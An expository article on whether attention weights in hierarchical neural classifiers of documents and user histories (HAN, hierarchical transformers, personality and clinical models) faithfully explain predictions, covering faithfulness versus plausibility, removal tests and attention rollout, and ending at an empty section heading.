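# Attention weights as explanations in hierarchical neural models of documents and user histories

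## Attention weights and what would make them an explanation

An attention weight is a number that a neural network computes for one part of its input. It sets that part's share in the summary the network uses to make its prediction. Networks that classify documents compute attention weights for words and sentences, and networks that classify people by their records compute them for social media posts, clinic visits or clicks. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like percentages. Developers often display them over the text as a heat map to show why the network made its prediction. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights do show this, and the answer depends on how the network calculates and on what a person wants to know when asking "why".

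The question was less pressing for older text classifiers because their inputs were features a person could read, mostly words and phrases with a count or weight attached. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes how newer systems turn text early on into long lists of numbers whose individual positions no longer have an easily understood meaning. An attention weight seems to restore some of the lost readability because it ties one number to one readable word.

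### From words to a class score

Such a network first turns each word into an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the word's meaning. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea to psychologists of the 1950s who rated words on three scales: how pleasant the thing is, how strong an emotion it provokes and how much control it exerts. "Heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6 on these scales. Current embeddings are much longer and are derived from which words appear near each other in large amounts of text. "Cherry" and "strawberry" both appear near "pie" and "sugar", while "digital" appears near "computer" and "data", so the two fruits have similar vectors and the vector for "digital" is far from both.

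A plain embedding gives "mouse" the same vector in a sentence about cats and in a sentence about computers. An encoder takes in a sequence of vectors, one per unit (a word, sentence, post, clinic visit or click), and outputs a sequence of the same length in which each vector also carries information from the units around it. These outputs are called contextualised vectors. In an imagined film review example from Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, the vector at the position of "movie" might consist of 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good".

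Encoders mix units in different ways. A recurrent encoder processes one unit at a time and combines each with the vector from the previous step, so later vectors retain traces of early words. Most recurrent text classifiers also make a second pass from end to start and join the two results, which gives each word's vector information from both sides. The common variants, LSTM and GRU, add learned gates that control how much of the old vector is kept at each step. A convolutional encoder applies the same small calculation to every window of a few neighbouring units, so a single layer mixes only close neighbours. A transformer updates each unit's vector in every layer with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions. These mixtures also use many sets of attention weights. The weights that people usually display for a hierarchical model only condense a finished sequence of contextualised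 vectors into one vector.

That condensing step is called pooling. The simplest version averages the vectors. Attentional pooling instead takes a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the input. A small learned function gives each contextualised vector a relevance score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 after the division. The network multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the products.

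Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights must also add up to 1 whatever the input contains. The words in a sentence of pure filler therefore still share a total weight of 1, and a word's weight can drop merely because another word's score went up.

The network uses the pooled vector to compute a score for each class, for instance one score for each star rating of a review. A second softmax, over the classes, turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts all the learned numbers together to make the predictions match the labels in a set of examples as closely as possible. In the standard set-up, the examples don't mark which words are important, so the relevance scores take whatever values help the network predict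 the right class.

### Why documents and histories are encoded in levels

A recurrent encoder has to carry information from the first word of a text to the last through every step in between. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) tested their model on six collections with average document lengths between 92 and 326 words. The longest document has 4,002 words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in a later draft of their textbook that training on the whole input at once may not be feasible for much longer sequences, and that the usual remedy is to cut the input into fixed-length segments.

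Documents are better divided along their existing structure. Words form sentences and sentences form a document; in a person's history, words form posts and posts form the history. A hierarchical encoder uses this structure. It encodes the words of each sentence and pools them into a sentence vector, then runs a second encoder over the sentence vectors and pools those into a document vector. An average-length film review in the collection that Yang and colleagues used has 14 sentences and 326 words. A flat recurrent encoder needs 326 consecutive steps to process it, while a hierarchical one needs about 23 for a typical sentence and then 14 for the document.

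Length has since become a weaker reason for using a hierarchical model, because large language models now work with contexts of tens or hundreds of thousands of words or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, August draft). The natural parts remain a good reason, and may be the better one for explanation. Someone who asks why a model flagged a person's account probably wants to see a few posts rather than a score for each of 50,000 words.

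The model has attention weights at each level. The word weights add up to 1 within each sentence, and the sentence weights add up to 1 across the document. According to Yang and colleagues, this arrangement often improved accuracy and gave insight into "which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Their first example is a short restaurant review in which "delicious" and "a-m-a-z-i-n-g" do most to convey the writer's approval. Later in the paper, heat maps show that the model gives high weight to words of that kind.

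This is the claim under examination, and it combines two statements, that the highlighted words are informative and that they contributed to the decision. A reader can check the first by reading the review. The second is about the model's calculation, so agreeing that "delicious" is informative does not verify it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The field has names for the two standards. In the definitions that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, adopt, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. (For a neural network, "reasoning process" can hardly mean anything but the calculation that led from input to output.)

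An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the rest, so they make better decisions. Yet the highlighted words played no special part in any of the predictions, so the explanations of the correct ones are plausible but unfaithful.

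Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give a real example of the reverse, an implausible explanation that appears to be accurate. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. They then explained individual predictions with their method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. The words LIME picked out included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word was a strong predictor of that class in the training data. LIME only approximates the classifier, and this count is a good part of what makes its explanation credible. The implausibility of the explanation also made it valuable, because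 it revealed that the 94% accuracy would not carry over to posts from elsewhere.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out testing it against correct labels supplied by people, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Better decisions by users are not proof of faithfulness either, as the punctuation example shows. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats helping users decide as a separate quality, utility, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. The difference between faithfulness and plausibility matters in practice, because a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be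 worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information, and with enough searching someone will find an input on which it doesn't match the model's behavior. A single counterexample therefore shows little more than that a method is imperfect. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

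### Three questions for a weight

The network computes an attention weight and multiplies a vector by it, so the weight is necessarily an accurate record of that step. Calling it unfaithful is therefore a little odd.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss a similar problem in models where one component selects some words and another predicts the class from those words alone. By the usual standard, the selection is a faithful explanation because the second component receives no other words. But the first component could select words near the beginning of the text for one class and near the end for the other, and the second could predict the class from their position and ignore the wording. A reader who took the highlighted words as the evidence would then be mistaken, even though the highlighting correctly shows which words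 the second component received. Similarly, whether an attention weight misleads depends on which question a reader takes it to answer, and readers use attention weights to answer at least three different questions.

The question "Where did the model look?" is about how much of the pooled vector came from each contextualised vector. The attention weights are exactly these proportions. However, Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the weights describe only one point in the computation, and the vectors at that point may already contain information from other words.

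*What changed the model's output?* Here a reader wants to know whether the score of the predicted class would have been different without this sentence or post, and by how much. This question is about the model's whole path from input to prediction. Answering it requires comparing the output with and without the unit, which a removal test does by deleting the unit or setting its weight to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reserves the word "attribution" for dividing one prediction into contributions from the separate inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this kind of question with a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change to get one, and for that purpose an input that the bank's model never uses should receive no credit, however closely it correlates with default in the population.

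An explanation may instead identify what in the world is evidence for the label. Chen and colleagues' contrasting example is a biologist looking for genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. If the expression levels of several genes rise and fall together, a model may use one gene and ignore the others. The biologist still wants to know about the others, because the model is only a tool and a gene can be good evidence without having affected its output.

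Conversely, an input can matter to a prediction without being evidence of the target on its own. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Haufe and colleagues also give an arithmetic version, in which the first input equals the target minus the second input, and the second is independent of the target. The best model adds the two inputs. If the target is 1 and the second input is 3, the first is −2 and the model correctly outputs 1. A removal test that sets the second input to 0 in the model and leaves the first alone changes the output to −2, which is a large effect. If the second quantity had really been 0, the first would have been 1 and the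 output would not have changed.

Something similar could happen with personal histories. A model that screens posts for signs of depression might use a person's habitual sarcasm as a baseline for interpreting a bleak remark. Deleting the sarcastic posts would change the prediction, but a clinician would be wrong to take them for symptoms. Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness alone is not enough for finding causes or choosing treatments, because both require knowing how the data came about. This seems right, and it applies even to perfectly faithful weights.

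The dispute over attention, which intensified in 2019, is about what changed the model's output. Yang and colleagues' phrase about words that "contribute" to a decision already suggests this question. Bastings and Filippova found that researchers who use attention as explanation often aim, explicitly or not, to identify the inputs most relevant to a prediction, and that they implicitly write for a developer who needs to know what the model did. Bastings and Filippova allow that attention may well be useful for a different user and goal, but they see no good argument for using it for this one, since other methods address the question directly.

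## How a hierarchical attention network builds a document vector

The heat maps of restaurant reviews came from a model that Yang and colleagues named the hierarchical attention network (HAN). It applies a series of steps to the words of each sentence, then applies the same steps to the sentences of the document.

### From words to a sentence vector

Call the $t$-th word of the $i$-th sentence $w_{it}$. The network looks up its embedding in a learned table $W_e$:

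$$x_{it} = W_e w_{it}$$

In the published set-up, each word embedding has 200 numbers. Only words that occur more than five times get their own embedding, and the rest share a single "unknown" embedding. If a heat map highlights a rare word, the reader sees the word itself, but the network received only the shared embedding.

A GRU then processes the sentence from left to right. At each word it computes a candidate vector $\tilde{h}_t$ from the new embedding and the previous state, and blends the candidate with that state:

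$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The update gate $z_t$ has entries between 0 and 1. Where an entry is 0.2, the new state keeps 80% of the old value and takes 20% from the candidate. Another gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. A second GRU does the same from right to left, and the network joins the two 50-number states into one contextualised vector $h_{it}$ of 100 numbers.

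To weigh the words, the network passes each of these vectors through a small layer whose tanh function squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1:

$$u_{it} = \tanh(W_w h_{it} + b_w)$$

It compares the result with a context vector $u_w$, a list of 100 learned numbers that is the same for every sentence of every document. The comparison is a dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the products. The softmax turns these scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the contextualised vectors is the sentence vector:

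$$\alpha_{it} = \frac{\exp(u_{it}^\top u_w)}{\sum_t \exp(u_{it}^\top u_w)}, \qquad s_i = \sum_t \alpha_{it} h_{it}$$

Yang and colleagues liken the context vector to a fixed query, "what is the informative word". The vector starts out random, and training adjusts it along with all the other parameters. All classes share this vector, so the network sets the attention weights before it computes any class score. A reader will therefore see the same highlighted words when asking why a review got five stars as when asking why it didn't get one star.

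### From sentences to a prediction

The second half has the same form, with its own parameters. A bidirectional GRU takes in the sentence vectors in order and gives each sentence a contextualised vector $h_i$. A sentence-level context vector $u_s$ supplies the scores:

$$u_i = \tanh(W_s h_i + b_s), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top u_s)}{\sum_i \exp(u_i^\top u_s)}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

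The document vector $v$ goes to the classifier, which computes the class probabilities $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c v + b_c)$. Training minimises the negative log probability of the correct class, summed over all documents. This loss has no term for the attention weights. A document adds 0.22 to the loss if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

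Take a review of three sentences: "The pasta was delicious. Our waiter forgot the drinks. Overpriced." If the dot products with $u_s$ are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, raising *e* to these powers gives about 6, 3 and 1. These add up to 10, so the sentence weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The network computes word weights with a separate softmax for each sentence. In the first sentence they might be 0.1 for "The", 0.3 for "pasta", 0.1 for "was" and 0.5 for "delicious". A softmax over a single number always returns 1, so "Overpriced", the only word in the third sentence (ignoring punctuation), gets a word weight of 1 whatever its score. That is twice the word weight of "delicious", but only because its sentence has no other words, so word weights from different sentences are not directly comparable.

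Multiplying each word's weight by the weight of its sentence puts the word weights on a common scale, with 0.30 for "delicious" and 0.10 for "Overpriced". These products add up to 1 over the whole document. They aren't exact shares of the document vector, because the sentence-level GRU transforms and mixes the sentence vectors between the word weighting and the sentence weighting. The weights also don't measure how much the predicted rating depends on each sentence, because that also depends on what the weighted vectors contain.

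### How much attention added to accuracy

Yang and colleagues trained their network on Amazon reviews, IMDB film reviews, three sets of Yelp reviews, and questions and answers from Yahoo. The Yahoo task was to sort the questions and answers into ten topics. They also trained a version that keeps the hierarchy but averages the vectors at both levels. This is equivalent to setting both context vectors to zero, which makes every score 0 and gives every unit the same weight. The table gives the percentage of documents each model classified correctly. The flat models, which don't use sentence boundaries, include both word-count methods and neural networks.

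| Collection | Best flat model | Hierarchy with averaging | Hierarchy with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp 2013 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Yelp 2014 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Yelp 2015 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| IMDB | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo | 71.2 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Amazon | 59.6 | 62.9 | 63.6 |

Attention scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than averaging on all six collections. The averaging hierarchy already scored 3.3 to 7.5 points higher than the best flat model, so 81% to 87% of the total improvement was achieved without attention. A third version, which takes the largest value at each position of the vectors, scored within 0.4 points of averaging on every collection.

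The comparison between flat and hierarchical models is less controlled than the one between averaging and attention, because Yang and colleagues took the flat results from earlier papers. Differences in embeddings or tuning may explain part of the gap. Such details may matter considerably, since LSTM-GRNN, an older hierarchical network without attention, scored 1.9 to 2.5 points below the averaging version on the Yelp and IMDB reviews. That difference is larger than the gain from attention on any collection.

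The gain from attention is nonetheless probably real. The Yelp 2013 test set has about 33,500 reviews, so 1.2 points means about 400 more correct predictions. For explanation, the network's high accuracy without attention is more interesting. A network that gives "the" and "delicious" equal weight can only classify this well if their vectors already contain the difference between them. The same may be partly true of the network with attention, and its attention weights would not show it.

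### Heat maps and the weights of "good" and "bad"

Yang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the weights are informative. The first is a set of heat maps for four documents, two from Yelp and two from Yahoo. Red marks the sentence weight and blue the word weight. For display they scale the word colours by

$$\sqrt{p_s}\, p_w$$

where $p_s$ is the sentence weight and $p_w$ the word weight. The square root keeps important words in unimportant sentences from vanishing. It also flattens real differences. In the pasta review, "delicious" would have a display value of 0.39 and "Overpriced" 0.32, so the two words would look nearly alike, although the plain products differ by a factor of three.

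The highlighted words make sense. In the restaurant reviews, they include "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible", while sentences full of words like "cocktails" and "pasta" are only faintly highlighted. In a question about why zebras have stripes, the highlighted words include "camouflage" and "predator". But there are only four documents, the network classified all of them correctly, and Yang and colleagues don't describe how they chose the documents.

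A more important example is a positive review whose writer says that they don't even like scallops and that these were amazing. According to Yang and colleagues, the remark about not liking scallops would look negative in isolation, but the network uses the surrounding sentences to work out that the review is positive and disregards the remark. They may be right, since the sentence-level GRU does pass information between sentences. However, the printed heat map, in which each line is a sentence, puts "i do n't .", "even ." and "like ." on separate lines. Fragments like these could get a low weight just because they contain so little information.

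For the second kind of evidence, Yang and colleagues collected the attention weights of "good" across the whole Yelp 2013 test set and found that they ranged from 0 to 1. In one-star reviews the weights cluster near the low end, and they shift higher as the star rating rises. The trend for "bad" is the reverse. The idea is that "good" matters less in a negative review, where it often follows "not" or refers to one redeeming detail.

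The network doesn't apply a fixed list of important words, because the same word gets very different weights in different places. The trend also shows that the weights vary with the rating, at least for these two words. But several things could produce such a trend. "Good" may have a low weight in an angry sentence because "terrible" is in the same sentence and takes most of the total weight. Sentence length also matters, since in a review that just says "Good." the word shares the total with few or no other tokens. And the word encoder combines information from across the sentence before the network computes the weights, so a low weight on "good" in "not good" doesn't show whether the network picked up the negation at "not" or at "good".

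Other researchers later ran removal tests on trained HANs, but neither exhibit includes one. The exhibits therefore show at most that the highlighted words are informative, not that they contributed to the decision.

Early users often overlooked this difference. Duppada (2018), in *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age*, trained HANs to recognise articles from unreliable news sources and presented the weights as insight into how the network decides. In one article about the Manchester Arena bombing, the sentence "breaking !" has a weight of 0.416, about ten times an equal share (0.04) in an average article of 25 sentences. Sensational openings are a plausible sign of unreliable news, but Duppada didn't test whether the network would have classified the article as reliable without that sentence. A high word weight on "breaking" also means little, because the only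 other token in its sentence is an exclamation mark.

### Pretrained transformers as segment encoders

From 2019 on, researchers replaced the word-level GRU with BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of general text. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its computation grows with the square of the text's length because every token exchanges information with every other. Splitting the text into segments solves both problems. Processing 5,000 tokens together involves 25 million token pairs, while processing them as 25 separate segments of 200 tokens involves 1 million.

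In *Hierarchical Transformers for Long Document Classification*, Pappagari, Żelasko and colleagues (2019) cut transcripts and newsgroup posts into overlapping 200-token segments, encoded each with BERT, and fed the vectors to either an LSTM or a small two-layer transformer. They also tried giving this second network only BERT's class probabilities for each segment, which allows a direct comparison with averaging those probabilities. The benefit of learning how to combine the segments depended heavily on the documents. On ten-minute telephone conversations about 40 topics, averaging reached 88.5% accuracy, the LSTM 91.2% and the small transformer 94.2%. On the much shorter newsgroup posts, the three were within 1.5 points of each other, and on customer satisfaction calls the transformer did slightly worse than averaging.

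Neither of these second networks has to produce a single weight per segment, and many later models don't either. In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022) encode segments with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, let the segment vectors exchange information in two more transformer layers, and then take the largest value at each position across the vectors. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2) become (3, 2), with one number from each segment. One could count how many values each segment contributes, but that count is not an attention weight.

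They also tested label-wise attention, an alternative that restores the weights. Each label $\ell$ has its own context vector $u_\ell$, and hence its own weights over the segments and its own document vector. A hospital discharge summary with 50 possible diagnosis and procedure codes gets 50 sets of weights, so a user can inspect the weights for one code at a time, which the original HAN doesn't allow. Label-wise attention raised the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) by 1.8 points on these summaries, but by only 0.1 on human rights cases with 10 possible labels.

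The segments may be less natural units than sentences. Dai and colleagues found that splitting documents at paragraph boundaries worked no better than splitting them into equal-length pieces on the human rights cases, and substantially worse on the discharge summaries. Letting neighbouring segments overlap helped. Equal-length and overlapping segments are awkward to show to a person, though, because an equal-length piece can start in the middle of a sentence and an overlapping one repeats text from its neighbour.

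In all these designs the segments stay separate until the upper layers. *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification* (Chalkidis, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which traces its models directly to the HAN, compares this with an interleaved layout. After a few layers within each segment, a cross-segment layer updates one summary token per segment, and the next layers mix the updated summary back into the segment's words. The interleaved layout performed best overall in tests with small models. A larger version was 40–45% faster than an equally sized Longformer, a transformer in which most tokens exchange information only with their neighbours, and used 10–20% less memory, with similar or better accuracy. However, interleaving removes a boundary that helps in reading the weights. A word's weight in the HAN depends only on its own sentence, whereas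 in an interleaved model a word on page one can influence the weights of words on page ten.

### What counts as "the weight" in a transformer

A HAN computes one weight per word and one per sentence. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own grid of weights from every position to every other. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) studies a model with six layers of eight heads, which produces 48 grids for each sentence. Anyone who wants to colour the words by attention must first reduce these grids to one number per word, and there is no agreed way to do so.

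Explanations usually start with the summary token's row of attention weights in the last layer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes two ways to combine these weights across heads, which are averaging them and taking the largest. The choice matters because different heads often concentrate on different parts of the document. Using only the last layer can also mislead, because by then each position holds a mixture of many words, so a high weight on the position of "pasta" need not be a high weight on the word itself.

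Abnar and Zuidema's rollout method tries to trace the attention weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself, because every transformer layer also passes its input straight through. It then multiplies the matrices from all the layers together. If the summary token gives a weight of 0.6 to a position, and that position gives 0.5 to "pasta" one layer below, the path contributes 0.3. Rollout adds up all the paths that lead to "pasta". A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass from each word to the top layer.

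In a model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, the last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the changes in output caused by blanking out one word at a time. The correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In a sentiment classifier, the same three scores had correlations of only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word.

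Later results also make rollout hard to recommend as a standard. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied it to six language models and found that it concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and was similar for different sentences. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed three attention-based scores for the same classifiers and compared them with the words that experts had marked as biased. On their measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. For one RoBERTa model, last-layer attention scored 0.492 and rollout 0.426, both no better than chance, while attention multiplied by its gradient scored 0.687. The comparison tests only plausibility, but it shows that "the attention weights of this model" can mean three different rankings of the words.

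Comparisons between types of model have the same problem. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) used raw weights for an LSTM and rollout for a transformer, which is reasonable, but the two sets of "attention" scores come from different calculations. The clearest case is a hierarchical transformer that ends in attentional pooling, which has a definite weight for each segment, although the weights inside the segments still depend on how one chooses to calculate them.

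### Hierarchical models in 2025 and 2026

Many uses are still in medicine and law, because their records are long and divide naturally into parts. The model closest to the original is one of those compared in *Temporal Data Requirement for Predicting Unplanned Hospital Readmissions* (2026). It runs a bidirectional LSTM with attention over each clinical note and another over the notes. *PaReGTA* (2026) encodes patient records visit by visit before pooling them, and cites Yang and colleagues for the view that this often improves both performance and interpretability. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) used a word-level transformer for the claims and facts of each case and a second transformer over the claims in a legal judgment prediction competition. *Hierarchical Ranking Neural Network for Long Document Readability Assessment* (2025) keeps recurrent encoders and context vectors to judge how hard a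 text is to read. Other researchers apply the same scheme to people's social media posts.

Some current hierarchical systems combine chunks of a document without attention weights. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) cuts clinical notes into 512-token chunks and averages their vectors, and *Skim-Aware Contrastive Learning for Efficient Document Representation* (2025) takes the average or maximum over chunks.

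Developers still present attention weights as explanations when a model has them, sometimes with more checks than in 2016. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* (Paolo, Greco and colleagues, 2025) predicts how long 231 patients will live from their clinical reports. A BERT-based model finds medical terms in the reports. Attention then pools the terms in each sentence, followed by the sentences for each patient. The model ranked patients by risk with a concordance of 0.639, where 0.5 is chance, while a plain average of all the terms reached 0.558. Attention over sentences alone reached 0.624, which was not significantly different statistically from the full model.

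Paolo and colleagues attribute one patient's high predicted risk of death mainly to other illnesses and certain drugs, because the sentences that mention them have the highest attention weights. Those weights are 0.081 and 0.069, which leaves 85% of the total on other sentences. "Mainly" therefore seems too strong, even if one accepts attention weights as reasons.

Paolo and colleagues' two checks are more informative. They retrained the model with shuffled survival data and compared the new weights with the old ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.578, where 1 means identical proportions, so the weights depend on what the model learned from the real outcomes. They also asked four medical experts to rate the highlighting for four patients, from complete disagreement (0) to complete agreement (4), and report 67.2% agreement, an average rating of about 2.7, between "neutral" and "agree".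 The experts would have given more importance to scan results and the diagnosis. Paolo and colleagues reply that nearly all the patients had the same diagnosis, so it could hardly help the model tell them apart. If they are right, the experts gave lower ratings to highlighting that correctly reflected the model's calculation.

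## How personal histories are encoded and how their weights are read

Sekulić and Strube (2020), in *Adapting Deep Learning Methods for Mental Health Prediction on Social Media*, applied the HAN to Reddit users. They treated each post as a sentence and each user as a document, and kept the rest of the design. Other histories consist of events instead of words. In a shopping or video app, these are actions such as views, likes and purchases. In a medical record, they can be clinic visits, as in the 2016 model RETAIN.

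The equations need little change for any of this, but the weights become harder to interpret.

### What changes from a document to a history

User histories have far more units than documents. The film reviews in Yang and colleagues' tests averaged 14 sentences, while the average user has about 620 posts in the Reddit depression collection used in *Multi-Aspect Transfer Learning for Detecting Low Resource Mental Disorders on Social Media* (Uban, Chulvi and Rosso, 2022). If the weight were spread equally, each sentence in such a review would get about 7% and each post in such a history about 0.16%. A post with a weight of 2% therefore stands out, at about twelve times an equal share, but the other posts still have 98% of the weight.

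People also repeat themselves, which divides the attention weight among similar posts. If a history has 100 posts, and one about sleepless nights has a relevance score of 3 while the rest score 0, the softmax gives that post a weight of 17%. If ten of the 100 posts are about sleepless nights and each scores 3, each gets 7%, and together they get 69%. The evidence is stronger, yet the weight of each post has fallen by more than half. Deleting one of the ten changes little, because the other nine still get 67% of the weight. Neither the weight of a single post nor the effect of removing it shows how much the sleeplessness mattered, and any attribution method needs a rule for dividing credit among near-copies.

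Time also matters more in a history than in a review, because most people write a review in one sitting, whereas a history can cover years in which its author changes. *Hierarchical Modeling for User Personality Prediction* (Lynn, Balasubramanian and Schwartz, 2020) uses Facebook messages from 2009 to 2011 and feeds them to a GRU from newest to oldest. The vector at an old message therefore also contains information from newer ones, so a high weight on a message from 2009 may partly reflect what the person wrote in 2011.

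Long histories often don't fit into memory, so researchers split them or drop posts. For training, Lynn and colleagues split each history into pieces of at most 500 messages, so a user with 1,250 messages became three training examples with the same personality scores. At test time, the model processed whole histories. In *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) kept only 16 posts per person out of hundreds or thousands. A dropped post gets no weight and doesn't appear in the heat map, so a viewer can't tell what it would have scored.

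For explanation, the biggest difference between reviews and user histories is probably the label. A star rating sums up the review, so a reader can check whether a sentence supports it. A diagnosis or a personality score describes the author and may not be visible in any single post. Uban and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that single posts were too short to predict from, so they grouped 50 consecutive posts at a time and gave each group the user's label. Fifty posts about football are labelled as depression if their author has reported the diagnosis. The training data doesn't mark which posts, if any, reveal an illness.

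### Personality scores from Facebook messages

Lynn and colleagues used data from 68,687 consenting Facebook users who had filled in a personality questionnaire and written at least 1,000 words. The average user had 165 messages with 3,619 words in total. The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Lynn and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the score for each trait. Each model has the same two levels as the HAN, with messages in place of sentences, but outputs a number instead of class probabilities.

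They tested the models on 1,943 users who had completed a longer, 100-item questionnaire. To find out what each level of attention added, they also trained versions that use only the last state of the GRU at that level instead. The table gives the correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores, corrected for the imprecision of the questionnaire. A value of 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

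| Trait | No attention | Words only | Messages only | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.601 | 0.612 | 0.621 | 0.626 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.506 | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.521 |
| Extraversion | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Agreeableness | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.521 | 0.509 |
| Neuroticism | 0.523 | 0.541 | 0.544 | 0.541 |

Message attention alone raised the correlation by 0.032 on average, and word attention alone by 0.012. Lynn and colleagues suggest that message attention has more effect because it comes later in the model, so fewer layers can dilute its effect. The word weights stayed roughly the same when they added message attention, so the gain seems to come from how the model combines messages rather than from better message vectors.

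The version without attention is a weak baseline, however. It reads the oldest message last, so information from newer messages has to persist through the remaining GRU steps to reach the final state. Lynn and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using models that replace both GRUs with averages. Replacing the plain averages with learned weights raised the correlation by 0.036 for openness, 0.025 for agreeableness, 0.021 for extraversion and 0.012 for neuroticism, and lowered it by 0.010 for conscientiousness. The gain for agreeableness is less than a third of the gain in the GRU comparison. An older regression model on word, phrase and topic features, with no message weights, was about as accurate as the full attention model, slightly better on three traits and slightly worse on two. This suggests that much of the evidence about personality is available without weighting some messages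 above others.

Lynn and colleagues then ranked each user's messages by weight and evaluated the model on only the top few percent and, separately, on only the bottom few percent. The high-weight messages gave much better predictions for every trait except conscientiousness. For agreeableness, accuracy stopped rising after very few high-weight messages, which Lynn and colleagues take to mean that informative messages are rare but extremely predictive.

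This is good evidence that high-weight messages tend to be informative about the trait, but it isn't yet evidence about what drove the prediction for one person. The model might rate a quiet person as outgoing because of hundreds of low-weight messages, even though the few high-weight ones suggest otherwise. Keeping only the high-weight messages would then make the prediction more accurate, but it would remove the messages behind the original prediction. Predictions can also change without changing the correlation. This would happen if dropping messages shrank every user's predicted distance from the average to a third of its original size. A test of faithfulness would have to compare each person's new prediction with the old one, not with the questionnaire.

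Lynn and colleagues also report no results for randomly chosen messages or for messages of equal length. If the model tends to give long messages high weights, the top 10% contains more text than the bottom 10% and might predict better for that reason alone.

To test the weights, two psychologists with experience in personality research compared 20 pairs of message sets per trait and chose the set in each pair that was more informative about the person. Both sets came from the same user, one with five messages from the top third by weight and the other with five from the bottom third. To control for length, all the messages were close to the user's average length. For openness and for agreeableness, each psychologist chose the high-weight set in 75% of the pairs (15 of 20), a result that guessing would match or exceed about 2% of the time. Their figures were 55% and 55% for conscientiousness,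 55% and 45% for extraversion, and 40% and 55% for neuroticism, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These poor results seem to have different causes. On extraversion, the two experts hardly agreed with each other, so single messages may not reveal much about it. On neuroticism, the experts' judgments largely matched each other but not the model's weights. The weights could be wrong, or the model could be using signs that psychologists don't look for. Lynn and colleagues say that their aim wasn't simply to validate the attention weights, and that personality psychologists aren't specifically trained to judge short posts. The experiment measures plausibility, and even by that standard the weights did well on only two of the five traits.

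### Depression and other disorders

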